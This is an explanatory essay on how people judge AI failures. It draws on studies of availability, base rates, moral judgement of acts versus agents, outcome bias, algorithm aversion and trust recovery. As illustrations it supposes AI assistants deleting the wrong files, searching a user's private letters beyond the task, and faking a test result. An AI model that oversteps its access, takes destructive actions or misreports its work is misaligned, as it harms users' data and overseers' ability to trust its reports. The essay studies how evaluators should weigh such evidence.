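An evaluator who doesn't know a system's failure rate may try to estimate it from memory. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which they called the availability heuristic. This usually works because common things are easier to recall, but it fails when examples are memorable for another reason.

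In one of their experiments, people listened to a recording of 39 names of well-known men and women. Some recordings named 19 very famous women, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 less famous men. The others named 19 very famous men and 20 less famous women. Of the 99 people who then judged whether they had heard more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names. Separate groups wrote down all the names they could remember. Their lists included, on average, 12.3 of the very famous people (out of 19) but only 8.4 of the others (out of 20).

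Some things are easier to recall because of how people search their memories. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K and R, appeared more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them. Words that begin with K are much easier to think of than words with K in third place. In another version of the study, offering payment for accuracy made no difference.

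People make similar errors about real risks. *Availability*, an online essay from Read the Sequences, describes a 1978 study in which Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked people to compare causes of death. Subjects thought that accidents killed about as many people as disease, when disease killed about 16 times as many, and that homicide was more common than suicide, when suicide was twice as common. The essay suggests that people talk more about murders. If so, the subjects may have accurately remembered what they had heard, but heard about a biased sample of deaths. An evaluator who learned about AI systems mainly from news of their failures would have the same problem.

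Expectations can also distort people's memory of which things occurred together. Tversky and Kahneman recount experiments by Chapman and Chapman, who showed untrained judges patients' drawings of people, paired with diagnoses. The judges greatly overestimated how often suspicious patients had drawn peculiar eyes, because people associate suspicion with eyes. The error persisted even when suspicious patients were less likely than others to have drawn such eyes. An evaluator who already thinks of AI agents as devious might similarly read a set of transcripts and remember cover-ups accompanying deletions more often than they did. She could correct this by going back and counting, provided she decides what counts as a cover-up before she starts.

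The evidence that vividness explains all these errors is mixed. Nisbett, Borgida and colleagues attributed base-rate neglect to it, arguing that statistics are remote and abstract while a single case is concrete. Bar-Hillel replied that the cab problem produces the same error even though the witness's accuracy is as abstract as the proportion of Green cabs. Another of her problems had two population statistics and no individual case, and 43% of 37 people gave an answer that ignored one of the statistics. People also neglected base rates when they read the description of Dick, which was bland. The experiment with famous names is better evidence that memorable examples inflate estimates of *frequency*, although fame is not quite the same as vividness.

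### The Volvo buyer

The best-known illustration of one case outweighing many is a thought experiment from "Popular Induction", a chapter by Nisbett, Borgida, Crandall and Reed. A man who wants a reliable car decides to buy a Volvo after reading in Consumer Reports, an American product-testing magazine, that both its experts and its readers favour the Volvo over the Saab. Then an acquaintance at a party tells him about a brother-in-law who sold his Volvo for junk after three years of expensive repairs. Most people feel that they would then reconsider buying one.

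The story should hardly matter if every owner counts equally. Suppose 50 of the 500 owners in the magazine's survey had serious trouble. Adding the brother-in-law makes it 51 of 501, which raises the rate from 10% to 10.2%.

In the newsletter essay *The half life of trust*, Stafford argues that the buyer may be reasonable to hesitate. The survey has reached him through a long chain of people he doesn't know. He can't tell how the magazine chose the owners, whether they were too proud to admit to faults, or whether the manufacturer had any influence. He can question the man at the party face to face. In Stafford's view, trust fades quickly as information passes from one person to the next, so even when the people who compiled a statistic have good reason to trust it, a reader may have much less.

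If the buyer trusts the survey no more than he would trust ten honest owners, one of whom had trouble, adding the brother-in-law makes it two in 11, and the rate rises from 10% to 18%. But distrusting the survey doesn't make the anecdote representative, because the man at the party might never have mentioned a Volvo that ran well. He was also describing someone else's car, so his story was secondhand.

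A reader commenting on Stafford's essay gives a stronger case for listening to one person. A plumber with good online ratings left a neighbour's water off for two days while he did another job, and couldn't be reached. The reader would refuse to hire him, because they think any plumber who does that once is a bad plumber. This is a claim about the likelihood ratio. A good plumber would very rarely abandon a customer like that, so this one story is much more informative than a report of a bad gearbox, which a good car can have by chance.

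Users of AI systems often have to rely on the seller's figures, because many of the published failure rates come from the companies that sell the systems. A user may reasonably discount such a rate, but a transcript of a stranger's conversation with the system can't replace it.

### Reading about a risk and living with it

The errors described so far mostly lead people to make too much of the case in front of them, but experiments with gambles show that people can also make too little of a rare event. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) describes an experiment in which 100 students faced choices such as losing 3 points for certain or taking a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse, with an average loss of 3.2 points. Half the students read a description of the options. The other half saw two unlabelled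 buttons, and each click showed them one outcome drawn from that button's option. They could click as often as they liked before making a single choice for real money.

Among the students who read the description, 64% chose the certain loss over the gamble with the rare large loss. Only 28% of those who had sampled did the same. The difference was in the expected direction in all six problems, though in one it was small enough to be due to chance.

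| Options | Rare event | Chose the first option after reading a description | Chose the first option after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lose 3 for certain, or a 10% chance of losing 32 | Losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| A 10% chance of winning 32, or win 3 for certain | Winning 32 | 48% | 20% |
| An 80% chance of winning 4, or win 3 for certain | Winning nothing | 36% | 88% |

Psychologists say that people "overweight" a rare event when they read its probability and "underweight" it when they learn about it from experience. These weights describe how people choose, not necessarily what they believe. Someone who reads that an assistant deletes the wrong files once in 100,000 tasks may fully accept the figure and still act as though the risk were greater.

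Much of the underweighting comes from small samples. The students clicked a median of 15 times across both buttons. Seven clicks on a button with a 10% outcome have a 48% chance of missing it, and 18 of the 25 students who sampled a button with a rare win of 32 never saw that win. Across all the problems, 78% of students saw the rare event less often than its probability implied. Their choices followed what they had seen. When the rare event was bad, 92% of those who had seen it less often than expected chose the option with that risk, compared with 50% of the rest.

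The gap is well established. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, report systematic differences between choices from description and choices from experience across about a dozen years of research. Researchers disagree about how much of the gap sampling explains. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, describe Fox and Hadar's view that people respond sensibly to what they have seen but have seen too little, and argue that sampling error isn't the whole explanation. If small samples were the only cause, showing people more sessions would close the gap. Otherwise, some people would still underweight a failure after seeing it at its true rate.

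Everyday use of an AI system gives a user much too small a sample to judge how often rare failures happen. Suppose a user has given 200 tasks to the reckless assistant from the earlier example, which makes a bad deletion once in 1,000 tasks. There is an 82% chance that she has never seen one. With the careful assistant, the chance is 99.8%. Having seen no bad deletions is therefore only slight evidence that she has the careful assistant, but it may well make her feel safe enough to stop keeping backups.

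Experience also has advantages. Hertwig and colleagues cite a review by Koehler and other work as evidence that people reason considerably better with base rates they have experienced directly. Doctors, for instance, properly account for how common a disease is among their own patients, but not when they are given such rates as numbers. This fits the underweighting results if the disease is common enough for a doctor to see it regularly. Almost no single user could learn from experience how often an event occurs if it happens once in 100,000 tasks.

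### A few transcripts and no denominator

Bar-Hillel cites a study in which Hammerton gave people a problem similar to the cab problem but left out the base rate. They showed no awareness that they lacked a figure they needed. Similarly, someone who receives four transcripts in which the coding assistant deleted the wrong files may not notice that the sender hasn't said how many sessions he searched.

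She will probably judge the assistant by how closely its behavior matches her idea of a reckless system, and pay little attention to how few assistants are reckless. If a colleague later asks how often the assistant deletes files, she will recall the four transcripts more easily than any uneventful session, and her estimate will probably be too high.

A fifth transcript of a deletion might not lower people's trust in the assistant, even if it should. In one version of the cab problem, Bar-Hillel added a second witness, right 70% of the time, who also identified the cab as Green. This should have raised the probability that the cab was Green from 41% to 62%. But 24 of 29 people answered 75%, the average of the two witnesses' accuracies (80% and 70%), which is lower than the usual answer when people hear only the better witness. People who average failures in the same way would be less alarmed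 by four serious deletions and a trivial one than by the four serious ones alone.

Telling her how many sessions there were in total should help, especially if the failure rate is given as a count, such as "four bad deletions in 400,000 sessions". The meta-analysis of natural frequencies suggests that many people would still misjudge what follows from the count. She may also believe it and avoid the assistant anyway, just as the students who read about the rare loss tended to avoid the gamble. Avoiding it might be the right decision if her files are irreplaceable.

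A colleague who has used the assistant 200 times without trouble will probably dismiss the transcripts as freak events. Hertwig and colleagues suggest a similar reason for disagreements between parents and doctors about vaccination. A parent reads that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after a particular vaccine. The doctor knows the same figure but has vaccinated many children and never seen a seizure. Neither the reader of the four transcripts nor her colleague can work out the failure rate from what they have seen, and averaging their opinions wouldn't produce it either. They would have to ask the sender how many sessions he searched and how he chose the four.

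## How people judge an act apart from the one who did it

Someone who reads a transcript in which an assistant makes a bad deletion judges the act, and usually the assistant too. Psychologists have studied how people make these two judgements about one another. In *A Person-Centered Approach to Moral Judgment*, Uhlmann, Pizarro and Diermeier (2015) argue that most theories of moral judgement concentrate on how people decide whether an act is wrong, either by its consequences or by a rule. They propose that people often care more about whether the person who did it is good or bad, and treat the act as a clue to this. Such clues are useful because a person's character helps to predict what he will do next. The idea comes partly from David Hume, who held that acts are fleeting while character lasts.

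If the account is right, people's judgement of an act can differ from their judgement of the person who did it. Tannenbaum, Uhlmann and Diermeier (2011), in *Moral signals, public outrage, and immaterial harms*, give the example of John Thain, who bought $28,000 curtains for his office with company money while cutting thousands of jobs at the bank Merrill Lynch. The curtains made him notorious, although his pay of $83.1 million a year cost the bank about 3,000 times as much.

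### A woman, a cat and a marble table

Tannenbaum and colleagues asked 68 undergraduates to compare two men who had each learned that his girlfriend had been unfaithful. One man beat up his girlfriend and the other beat up his girlfriend's cat. Answers ran from 1 (definitely the man who beat the woman) to 7 (definitely the man who beat the cat). When asked whose act was more immoral, the students gave an average answer of 3.04, so they thought it worse to beat the woman. On questions about character, such as which man was more sadistic or less likely to have normal human feelings, the average was 4.47, so they thought slightly worse of the man who beat the cat. About three-quarters of the students showed this split in their own answers.

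Seeing the men side by side might have encouraged people to contrast them. In a second experiment, 273 adults each read about only one man and rated either his act or his character from 0 to 100.

| Judgement (higher is worse) | Beat his girlfriend | Beat his girlfriend's cat |
|---|---|---|
| The act | 80.0 | 73.0 |
| The man's character | 51.0 | 61.4 |

The differences are moderate and in opposite directions, about a third of a standard deviation for the act and half of one for character. Psychologists call this pattern an act-person dissociation.

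It isn't necessarily an error. Tannenbaum and colleagues cite research in which cruelty to animals strongly predicted other antisocial behaviour. But their own experiments measured only how revealing people thought an act was. They didn't compare these opinions with how often cruel and decent men do such things, so we can't tell from the experiments whether the opinions were accurate.

Their last experiment concerned a decision with a price. Eighty-one adults chose between two candidates for chief executive. One wanted $2 million a year, and the other wanted $1 million plus a signing bonus worth $40,000. Depending on the group, the bonus was cash, a marble table, or a marble table engraved with the candidate's portrait. On a scale from −3 to 3, where positive numbers favoured the cheaper candidate, the average hiring preference was 0.83 with the cash, −0.54 with the plain table and −1.04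 with the portrait. People who heard about the portrait therefore preferred, on average, to pay about $960,000 more in the first year to avoid the man who asked for it. (The preference against the plain table was small enough to be chance, although it clearly differed from the preference with cash.)

People also rated how much each request revealed about the candidate. These ratings accounted for about a fifth of the bonus's effect on their opinions of the candidates. The rest must have another explanation, such as a simple dislike of extravagance.

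### Offensive acts that harm nobody

In *Acts, Persons, and Intuitions*, Uhlmann and Zhu studied acts that disgust people without hurting anyone. They compared each act with a theft, and asked some people to judge the act and others to judge the character of the man who did it, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Acts compared | Wrongness of the offensive act and the theft | Badness of character, offender and thief |
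|---|---|---|
| Eating a dog killed by a truck, or keeping dried beef that fell off a truck | 3.72 and 4.13 | 4.70 and 3.55 |
| Eating the dog, or stealing a steak from an unlocked truck | 3.61 and 6.11 | 5.00 and 5.63 |
| A sexual act with a dead chicken, or stealing a chicken | 4.78 and 6.11 | 5.91 and 4.70 |

Relative to the theft, the offensive act always drew harsher judgement of the man than of the act. He did not always seem the worse man, though, since people rated the thief who took the steak as worse. Each experiment was small, with 74 to 100 people divided among four groups.

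Uhlmann and Zhu's explanation is that theft has plausible outside causes, such as poverty, whereas it is hard to think of one for the act with the chicken. In the chicken experiment, people found it harder to explain why the offensive act was wrong than why the theft was, but easier to explain their opinion of the man who did it than their opinion of the thief.

Uhlmann and Zhu expected ratings of how revealing an act was to predict judgements of character better than judgements of the act, but the ratings predicted both about equally well.

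People could also judge a coding assistant's act differently from the assistant itself. Suppose one assistant deletes a valuable folder because it misreads a path, and another, asked to fix a program, searches the user's private letters but changes nothing. The first does more damage, but an evaluator might worry more about the second, because the deletion has an innocent explanation and the search is hard to explain by the task.

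### What makes an act seem revealing

People judge the same injury very differently depending on whether it was intended. Protzko and Schooler (2023), in *Moral contamination*, described a child who runs into a man and ends up with a broken arm. In one version the man angrily shoves the child to the ground, and in the other he doesn't see the child coming. People rated the shove near the top of the scale for immorality and blame, and the collision at the bottom. Intention can also affect memory. In an experiment that Uhlmann and colleagues describe, people remembered a restaurant bill as larger when the customer had deliberately left without paying than when he had forgotten to pay.

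An act with several plausible motives reveals less about the person who did it. Uhlmann and colleagues give this as one reason bad acts tend to seem more informative than good ones. People often do good to improve their reputations, but seldom steal for that reason.

People also consider how easily someone could have done otherwise. They blame a man less for an attack if he was overcome by rage. Likewise, the coding assistant's deletion would seem more revealing if it could easily have stopped and asked the user than if she had ordered it to finish without asking questions. But outside pressure does not excuse everything. In another experiment that Uhlmann and colleagues describe, hijackers force an airline passenger to kill a fellow hostage. People held him more responsible if he had wanted the man dead anyway. Quick decisions and decisions that require a personal sacrifice also seem more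 informative about character.

Uhlmann and colleagues list rarity among the things that make an act informative, and the students in the cat experiment agreed that beating a cat was less common than beating a girlfriend. But students who thought beating a cat was especially rare did not judge the man's character more harshly, and adjusting for perceived rarity did not remove the difference between judgements of the act and judgements of his character.

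Bayes' rule suggests why rarity alone is a poor guide to character. Naming temporary files after composers may be extremely unusual for an assistant, but a reckless assistant is no more likely to do it than a careful one. An act counts against someone's character when it is both rare among decent people and more common among others. Tannenbaum and colleagues asked only how common the acts were overall, so they didn't test this.

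Concealment combines several of these features. Someone who hides what he did probably knew that others would object, and hiding it took effort, so the act is less likely to have been an accident. None of the experiments described here varied concealment by itself, so they can't show how much weight people give it. Concealment also doesn't establish the motive, as the Hugging Face incident showed.

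### The person or the situation

In 1967 the psychologist Harold Kelley proposed that people trace an act to its cause much as a scientist would, by looking at what varies along with it. His covariation test has three parts, which psychologists call consensus, distinctiveness and consistency. For the coding assistant they would be:

| Question | Answer that points to the assistant | Answer that points to the situation |
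|---|---|---|
| Would other assistants do this here? | No | Yes |
| Does this assistant do such things in other situations? | Yes | No |
| Does it do it again when this situation recurs? | Yes | Yes |

If the answer to the last question is no, the cause was probably temporary. For a model, the answer will usually be a proportion rather than a yes or no.

Testers can't answer any of the three questions from a single transcript, but they can by running the model again, as Wang and colleagues did when they rebuilt reported incidents. Several models made the reported mistakes, which nearly vanished when the researchers removed the suspected cause, so by Kelley's test the situation explains much of what went wrong. But even with the cause present, most runs did not go wrong, so the situation did not make the mistakes inevitable.

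People often infer character without asking these questions, even when they know that the situation explains the act. In a 1967 study by Edward Jones and Victor Harris, subjects read an essay for or against Fidel Castro, then the leader of Cuba, and estimated what its writer really thought. Even subjects who were told that the writer had been assigned a side tended to think that the writer of a pro-Castro essay favoured Castro more than the writer of an anti-Castro essay did. Psychologists call this correspondence bias, or the fundamental attribution error.

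A slight inference might be reasonable, since people may find it easier to argue well for something they believe, but the error is to infer too much. The tendency also varies between cultures. Tannenbaum and colleagues cite evidence that East Asians and Westerners both explain behaviour by personality, but that East Asians take more account of the situation.

Readers of AI transcripts are worse off than readers of the essays because they may not know what situation the assistant was in. If the harness dropped the user's instructions, as in some of Zhong and colleagues' reports, but the transcript still shows them before the deletion, the assistant appears to have ignored its user.

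Accident investigators can use the substitution test, which the psychologist James Reason helped to popularise in the 1990s. The investigator imagines replacing the person involved with someone who has similar training and experience, and only the information available at the time. If the substitute would probably have done the same, there is little point in blaming the individual, and the investigator should look at the equipment, procedures or training. Investigators can apply the test by asking the person's colleagues whether they could be sure they would have acted differently.

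The verdict depends on who or what is substituted for the coding assistant. Another current model might well make the same mistake, whereas a careful human engineer might have checked what the command would delete. The test can also excuse a bad habit that a whole profession shares. And it is a test of blame, not of whether to rely on the assistant. If every available assistant would have deleted the folder, the user has no reason to blame hers in particular, but she has a good reason not to give any of them access to her files.

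### Judging a decision by its result

The substitution test is hard to apply fairly once the investigator knows how things turned out, because of outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision partly by its result. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey published experiments in which students judged medical decisions and gambles. In one case, a surgeon decides to perform a risky heart operation. Some students read that the patient recovered and others that he died, but everything the surgeon knew beforehand was the same. Students tended to rate the decision as worse if it had ended badly. In some of the experiments, they also rated the decision maker as less competent or were less willing to let him decide for them. When asked, students generally said that the result should not affect such judgements.

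When an evaluator doesn't know how someone made a decision, the result can be legitimate evidence of the decision's quality. If a transcript omits the checks that an assistant ran before deleting a folder, the loss of valuable files makes it more likely that the checks were poor. But the students in Baron and Hershey's study already had the information available to the decision maker, so they could learn almost nothing more from the patient's death about whether the surgeon had chosen well.

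Outcome bias can make evaluators too lenient as well as too harsh. An evaluator who judges by results would probably forgive the two agents that tried to delete scratch tables, but condemn another agent for the same command if the table turned out to matter. One precaution is to have someone rate the decision from a transcript that stops before the result.

Outcome bias is also different from an act-person dissociation. In the experiment with the cat, people judged the person by what the act revealed rather than by how much harm it did. The students who read about the surgeon let the harm affect their opinion of his decision, even though it revealed nothing more about him. An evaluator could make both kinds of judgement about the same transcript.

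### When the two judgements affect each other

The person-centred account allows that judgements of an act and of the person who did it can partly overlap, and several experiments show that they do. In Uhlmann, Zhu and Diermeier's *When Actions Speak Volumes*, 82 adults compared a manager who punched a coworker with one who muttered a racial slur to himself. They thought the punch was the worse act but that the man who used the slur had the worse character.

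The same researchers then asked 249 adults to compare stealing a car with privately defacing a picture of Martin Luther King Jr. Among people who judged the acts first, more said the defacing showed worse character than said it was the more immoral act. This difference disappeared among people who judged character first, because more of them said the defacing was the more immoral act. Similarly, an evaluator who first asks whether an assistant is untrustworthy might rate the deletion it made as more serious than she otherwise would. She can reduce this risk by scoring severity first.

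Protzko and Schooler tested whether knowing about a person's past changes how people judge what he did. In their first experiment, 68 people read about a man who impulsively ran into a burning building to save a child's kitten. On a seven-point scale of how moral this was, they gave it an average of 6.2 when they knew nothing else about him and 5.4 when they had read that he had raped and assaulted seven women. The difference remained in a later experiment when the researchers left out everyone who suspected him of a hidden motive. In another experiment, about 1,500 people read about a man who rescued a stolen purse. They gave him slightly less credit if he had divorced his wife when she lost her job, even when they believed that a computer had picked this fact about him at random.

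People blamed a man who deliberately broke a child's arm about equally whether he was a rapist, a volunteer at a homeless shelter or a stranger. But his past did affect how likely they thought he was to shove another child. They put the chance at about 60% for the volunteer, 79% for the stranger and 87% for the rapist.

The evidence for this asymmetry is weaker than the evidence that a bad past reduces credit for a good act. The broken-arm experiment split only 206 people among six versions, and Protzko and Schooler acknowledge that they can't rule out a small effect. They also report one attempt, with 206 people, that failed to repeat the kitten result.

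Murray, O'Neill and colleagues, in *Blame for Hum(e)an beings*, found that good character reduces blame. They told 151 people about a man who took his roommate's ice cream or spoiled a television show for him, and made clear whether he had done it on purpose. After rating how much he was to blame, people learned that he had a good or bad trait, such as being usually honest or usually dishonest, and could raise or lower their rating by up to three points. On average, they added 1.76 points for a bad trait and took off 0.52 for a good one.

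The two sets of results may not conflict. The trait in this experiment was relevant to the wrong, whereas volunteering at a shelter has little to do with shoving children. Murray and colleagues tested relevance directly in a second experiment. Relevant traits changed blame by 0.76 points in the expected direction, while irrelevant ones, such as poor hygiene, changed it by 0.14 points, which could have been chance.

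The wrongs were also much less serious. Murray and colleagues point out that an honest person can occasionally lie and remain honest, so it matters whether a lie was a lapse or part of a pattern. But nobody would think a man was kind if he had murdered his roommate's cat even once, so a pattern matters much less in that case.

Much of the disagreement about rare AI failures may come from the distinction between judging an act and judging the one who did it. Someone who sees a bad deletion as a lapse will want to know how often it happens. Someone who thinks no acceptable assistant would ever do it will not care about the 400,000 sessions in which nothing went wrong. This second view is a strong claim about the likelihood ratio, and researchers can check it by finding out whether otherwise careful assistants ever make such deletions.

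This research also warrants some general caution. When 25 research groups retested ten unpublished findings on moral judgement from Uhlmann and his collaborators, only six met every criterion for replication. The comparison of the woman and the cat was not among the ten because it had already been published.

### One continuing character

All these experiments asked people to judge other people, so moral judgements of chatbots need separate evidence. Some of the ideas easily apply to chatbots, since Kelley's questions suit anything that acts repeatedly and outcome bias is a fault in the evaluator, whatever she is judging. Other parts of the account assume that the act was done by a person with a single, lasting character.

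The first assumption is that bad traits go together. People suspect that a man who beats a cat is also dangerous to humans, and research on animal cruelty gives them some reason to. That research is about humans, so an evaluator who sees an assistant fake a test result can't assume that it is also more likely to delete files, though the inference would be natural with an employee. She would have to measure whether the two behaviors go together in that model.

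A second assumption is that whoever acted has an underlying character for the act to reveal. In their last experiment, with 351 people, Murray and colleagues asked how much taking the ice cream reflected the kind of person the man was "deep down inside". The answers partly explained why learning that he was honest or dishonest changed how much people blamed him. It isn't clear what would be equivalent to this character in an assistant whose behaviour depends on a model, a harness and a set of instructions, any of which its developer can replace.

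People also expect character to persist. When they see a man shove a child, they use it to predict how he will act later, which works only if his character stays much the same. A developer can change the model while keeping the product's name, so a deletion last year may be poor evidence about the assistant on sale today. But it is evidence about every copy of the model that made the deletion.

Finally, people blame each other partly to change each other's behavior. Murray and colleagues suggest that people blame a dishonest roommate partly to make her more honest. A user who scolds an assistant may get an apology, but the model will have the same tendencies in the next session unless the product saves something from the conversation or the developer uses it in training.

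## How trust in AI changes after people see it fail

When a coding assistant deletes the wrong folder, its user may trust it less, use it less, or both, and she may start to doubt other assistants too. Researchers have studied these reactions by showing people the failures of forecasting models, self-driving cars and chatbots. Trust usually falls at first, but researchers are less sure how far it falls, how quickly it returns and which failures damage it most, partly because hardly any of the experiments used truly rare failures.

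### Algorithm aversion and the first failure

In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported five experiments on what they called algorithm aversion. Participants chose whether to rely on a statistical model or a human for forecasts, such as how well business students would do. Before choosing, some watched the model make forecasts, some watched the human, and others watched both or neither. Their bonus depended on how accurate their chosen forecaster was. People who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

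Algorithm aversion comes mostly from seeing algorithms make errors, not from disliking them from the start. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung summarise the research as showing that people have no preference between a human adviser and an algorithm until they know how each performs.

The people in these experiments were right to notice the model's errors, but they made a mistake in choosing a human forecaster who made worse ones. A user whose AI assistant deletes the wrong folder could make the same mistake if she goes back to tidying her files by hand without considering how often she deletes the wrong folder herself.

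Later research has qualified the original finding. Longoni and colleagues cite work by Berger and others in which people did not penalise an algorithm more than a human if the algorithm could learn from its errors. This makes some sense, because a mistake is more likely to be repeated if whoever made it cannot improve. Other researchers have found "algorithm appreciation", a preference for algorithms over people, in tasks such as estimating a number.

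Researchers who study how people work with machines have described a first-failure effect. When automation has seemed reliable for a long time, its first failure tends to surprise the operator and damage trust more than later failures do. The usual explanation is that people expect too much of machines. *Learning From the Slips of Others* (de Visser, Beatty and colleagues, 2018) cites proposals that people picture automation as always performing perfectly and never varying.

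A user who thinks her AI assistant is likely to be perfect should react strongly to its first failure. Suppose she at first thinks it equally likely that her coding assistant never makes a bad deletion and that it makes one in every 100 tasks. After 100 tasks without a bad deletion, she should estimate the failure rate at about 0.27%. The first bad deletion shows her that the assistant isn't perfect and raises her estimate to 1%, almost four times as high. A second leaves it at 1%. Her strong reaction to the first failure is reasonable given what she believed, but she had no good reason to believe that a coding assistant might be perfect.

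De Visser and colleagues looked for signs of broken expectations in people's brain activity. They analysed recordings from 19 of 21 people, made while an algorithm repeatedly judged which way an arrow pointed. Some algorithms were right 90% of the time and others 60%. One brain signal, which probably reflects awareness of an error, differed between the more and less reliable algorithms and correlated with how much people said they trusted them. However, the researchers averaged each person's response over about 43 errors for each of the more reliable algorithms, so their results don't isolate the effect of the first error.

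### How fast trust falls and returns

Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, measured trust while 40 people used a driving simulator with a car that steered itself and controlled its own speed. The drivers could watch YouTube videos but remained responsible for safety. They rated their current trust in the system aloud, from 1 to 7, eight times in each 15-minute drive.

In one drive, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. This happened near the start for half the drivers and near the end for the others. The researchers expected an early failure to reduce trust more, because drivers would not yet understand the system well enough to make sense of the failure. Trust fell by 31% on average after an early failure and by 35% after a late one, a difference that could easily be chance. But with only about 20 drivers in each group, the experiment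 could have missed a real difference of ten percentage points in either direction.

It was also a weak test of the first-failure effect, because every driver had just finished another drive in which the car swerved slightly four times. The researchers told them that each drive used a different version of the system, but some drivers may still have expected trouble on the third drive.

Trust recovered quickly. Among drivers who met the failure early, it was already rising ten seconds after the second swerve ended, and it returned to its earlier level during the drive. Drivers also watched the road more after the car first swerved, then soon went back to their videos. (The paper's conclusion states that monitoring decreased after the failure, but its results show an increase.)

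The researchers treat this recovery as a sign that drivers adjust their trust sensibly, and suggest helping them do so faster. But these drivers may have started trusting the car again too soon. Two swerves in 33 kilometres is a rate of about 600 per 10,000 kilometres, and nobody had told the drivers that the fault was fixed. About 24 kilometres remained after the second swerve. If swerves had kept occurring at random at the same rate, the car would still have had about a one in four chance of finishing without another, so a clean finish was only modest evidence that the fault had gone.

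Ebinger and colleagues also compared a low-risk drive in sunshine with a high-risk drive in heavy rain. For the high-risk drive, they told drivers that half their pay depended on their performance. Average trust was lower in the high-risk drive (3.8, compared with 5.7 in the low-risk drive). Drivers also took over the controls more often (3.3 times, compared with 1.3) and spent less of the time looking at the video (27%, compared with 42%).

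The experiment can't show whether the higher stakes alone lowered trust in the high-risk drive, because the car also swerved slightly during that drive, which was evidence that it was less reliable. All the drivers also did the low-risk drive first, although the researchers argue that more practice would have raised trust in the second drive.

### Failures on tasks that people find easy

Some failures look worse because almost anyone would have avoided them. When people judge one another, they are generally right to treat failure at an easy task as stronger evidence of low ability than failure at a hard one. Suppose a strong mathematics student gets an easy sum wrong 1% of the time and a weak student 20% of the time. A wrong answer then multiplies the odds that the student is weak by 20. If the strong student fails a hard problem 60% of the time and the weak student 90%, failing it multiplies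 those odds by only 1.5.

The tasks that are hard for an AI system are not always hard for people, so its failure on an easy sum may be no more revealing than a failure on a difficult problem. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) propose that people nevertheless judge AI as they would judge a person, a habit the paper calls human projection.

They tested this with 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from an international school test. They measured difficulty by the share of people who got each problem wrong. The version of ChatGPT they used, GPT-3.5, answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the average person, and its success had no measurable relationship to how hard people found a problem. (Later models do much better at mathematics, so the result is about how people reason and not about what AI can do now.)

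In one experiment, 911 people predicted whether ChatGPT would solve a problem, saw whether it had solved a different one, and then revised their prediction. Another 222 did the same for a randomly chosen human. People expected ChatGPT to do worse on harder problems, but this tendency was about half as strong as it was for the human. They lowered their predictions more after a failure on an easy problem than after a failure on a hard one, and raised them more after a success on a hard problem than after a success on an easy one.

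Projecting human abilities onto AI can make people rely on it too much as well as too little. In one experiment, people repeatedly chose whether to give a task to a human or an AI. The AI succeeded 66% of the time on both sets of tasks, while humans succeeded 78% of the time on one set and 23% on the other. People earned most by using the AI only for the tasks humans usually failed. After 60 choices with feedback, 34% of those who had dealt with a humanlike AI wanted to use it for everything, compared with 15% of those who had dealt with a plain "black box". Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of that difference is uncertain.

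Dreyfuss and Raux then studied Dewey, a real chatbot that answers parents' questions. They collected pairs of conversations in which Dewey gave equally useless answers to the same question, but one answer was stranger. In their hypothetical example, a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. An answer about where to install the seat is useless but understandable, whereas an answer about the best brand of baby food is bizarre.

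About 450 current or expecting parents saw the more reasonable errors, and about 450 saw the stranger ones. The stranger errors reduced trust by 75% more. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who saw the stranger errors asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Only 1.3% of those who saw the stranger errors (about 6 people) and 3.3% of the others (about 15) went on to use it, so the evidence about actual use is weak.

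Dreyfuss and Raux regard this reaction as excessive because most of Dewey's answers were very useful. That shows the parents would have been wrong to dismiss Dewey, but not how much a bizarre answer should have lowered their opinion of it. That depends on how often worse chatbots give bizarre answers, which we can't learn from one chatbot's record.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested the idea with a different task. They registered their predictions before collecting data from 577 American adults. Each person watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, from a simple chain of three boxes to more complicated ones. The tool failed on one, three or five of the ten. Its failures fell on the simplest diagrams for some groups and on the most complex for others.

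People then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, and would earn 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. This gives people a reason to bid what they think the chance is worth.

More errors led to lower bids, which averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. But the researchers did not find the extra penalty they had predicted for errors on easy tasks. Bids averaged 23 cents after easy-task errors and 25 after hard-task errors, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experiment might have missed a penalty of a cent or two.

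The exception was people who said they rarely or never read or watched anything about AI. Those who saw five errors bid significantly less when the errors were on easy diagrams. People who followed AI more closely showed no such difference. Anthis and colleagues found this by searching the data afterwards. They corrected for the number of comparisons, but the finding still needs to be tested in a new study.

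A possible explanation is that people who follow AI have learned that it fails at odd things, and no longer find such failures revealing. The study's design may also have contributed, because the ten diagrams appeared in order of difficulty, which made a pattern in the errors easy to see. If a tool fails only on simple diagrams, its user can learn to draw those herself, however strange the failures are. The parents in Dreyfuss and Raux's study had no such pattern to learn from.

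The two teams also measured different things. Dreyfuss and Raux asked for predictions and levels of trust, while Anthis and colleagues mainly measured what people would pay. When Anthis and colleagues asked how useful people expected AI to be, errors on easy diagrams did lower the ratings more than errors on harder ones, though the difference was only just significant in a one-sided test. People may think worse of a system after it makes an error on an easy task without changing how they use it.

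People bid only 6 cents less for a try with the tool after seeing five errors than after seeing one, so the bids also don't suggest that users abandon a tool as soon as it errs. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding as often as she had seen would have valued a try at 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five, a drop of 20 cents. The actual bids were lower than both values. People had to write their own instructions for the tool, so some of their caution may have come from doubting their ability to do that rather than from doubting the tool.

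### When one system's failure counts against others

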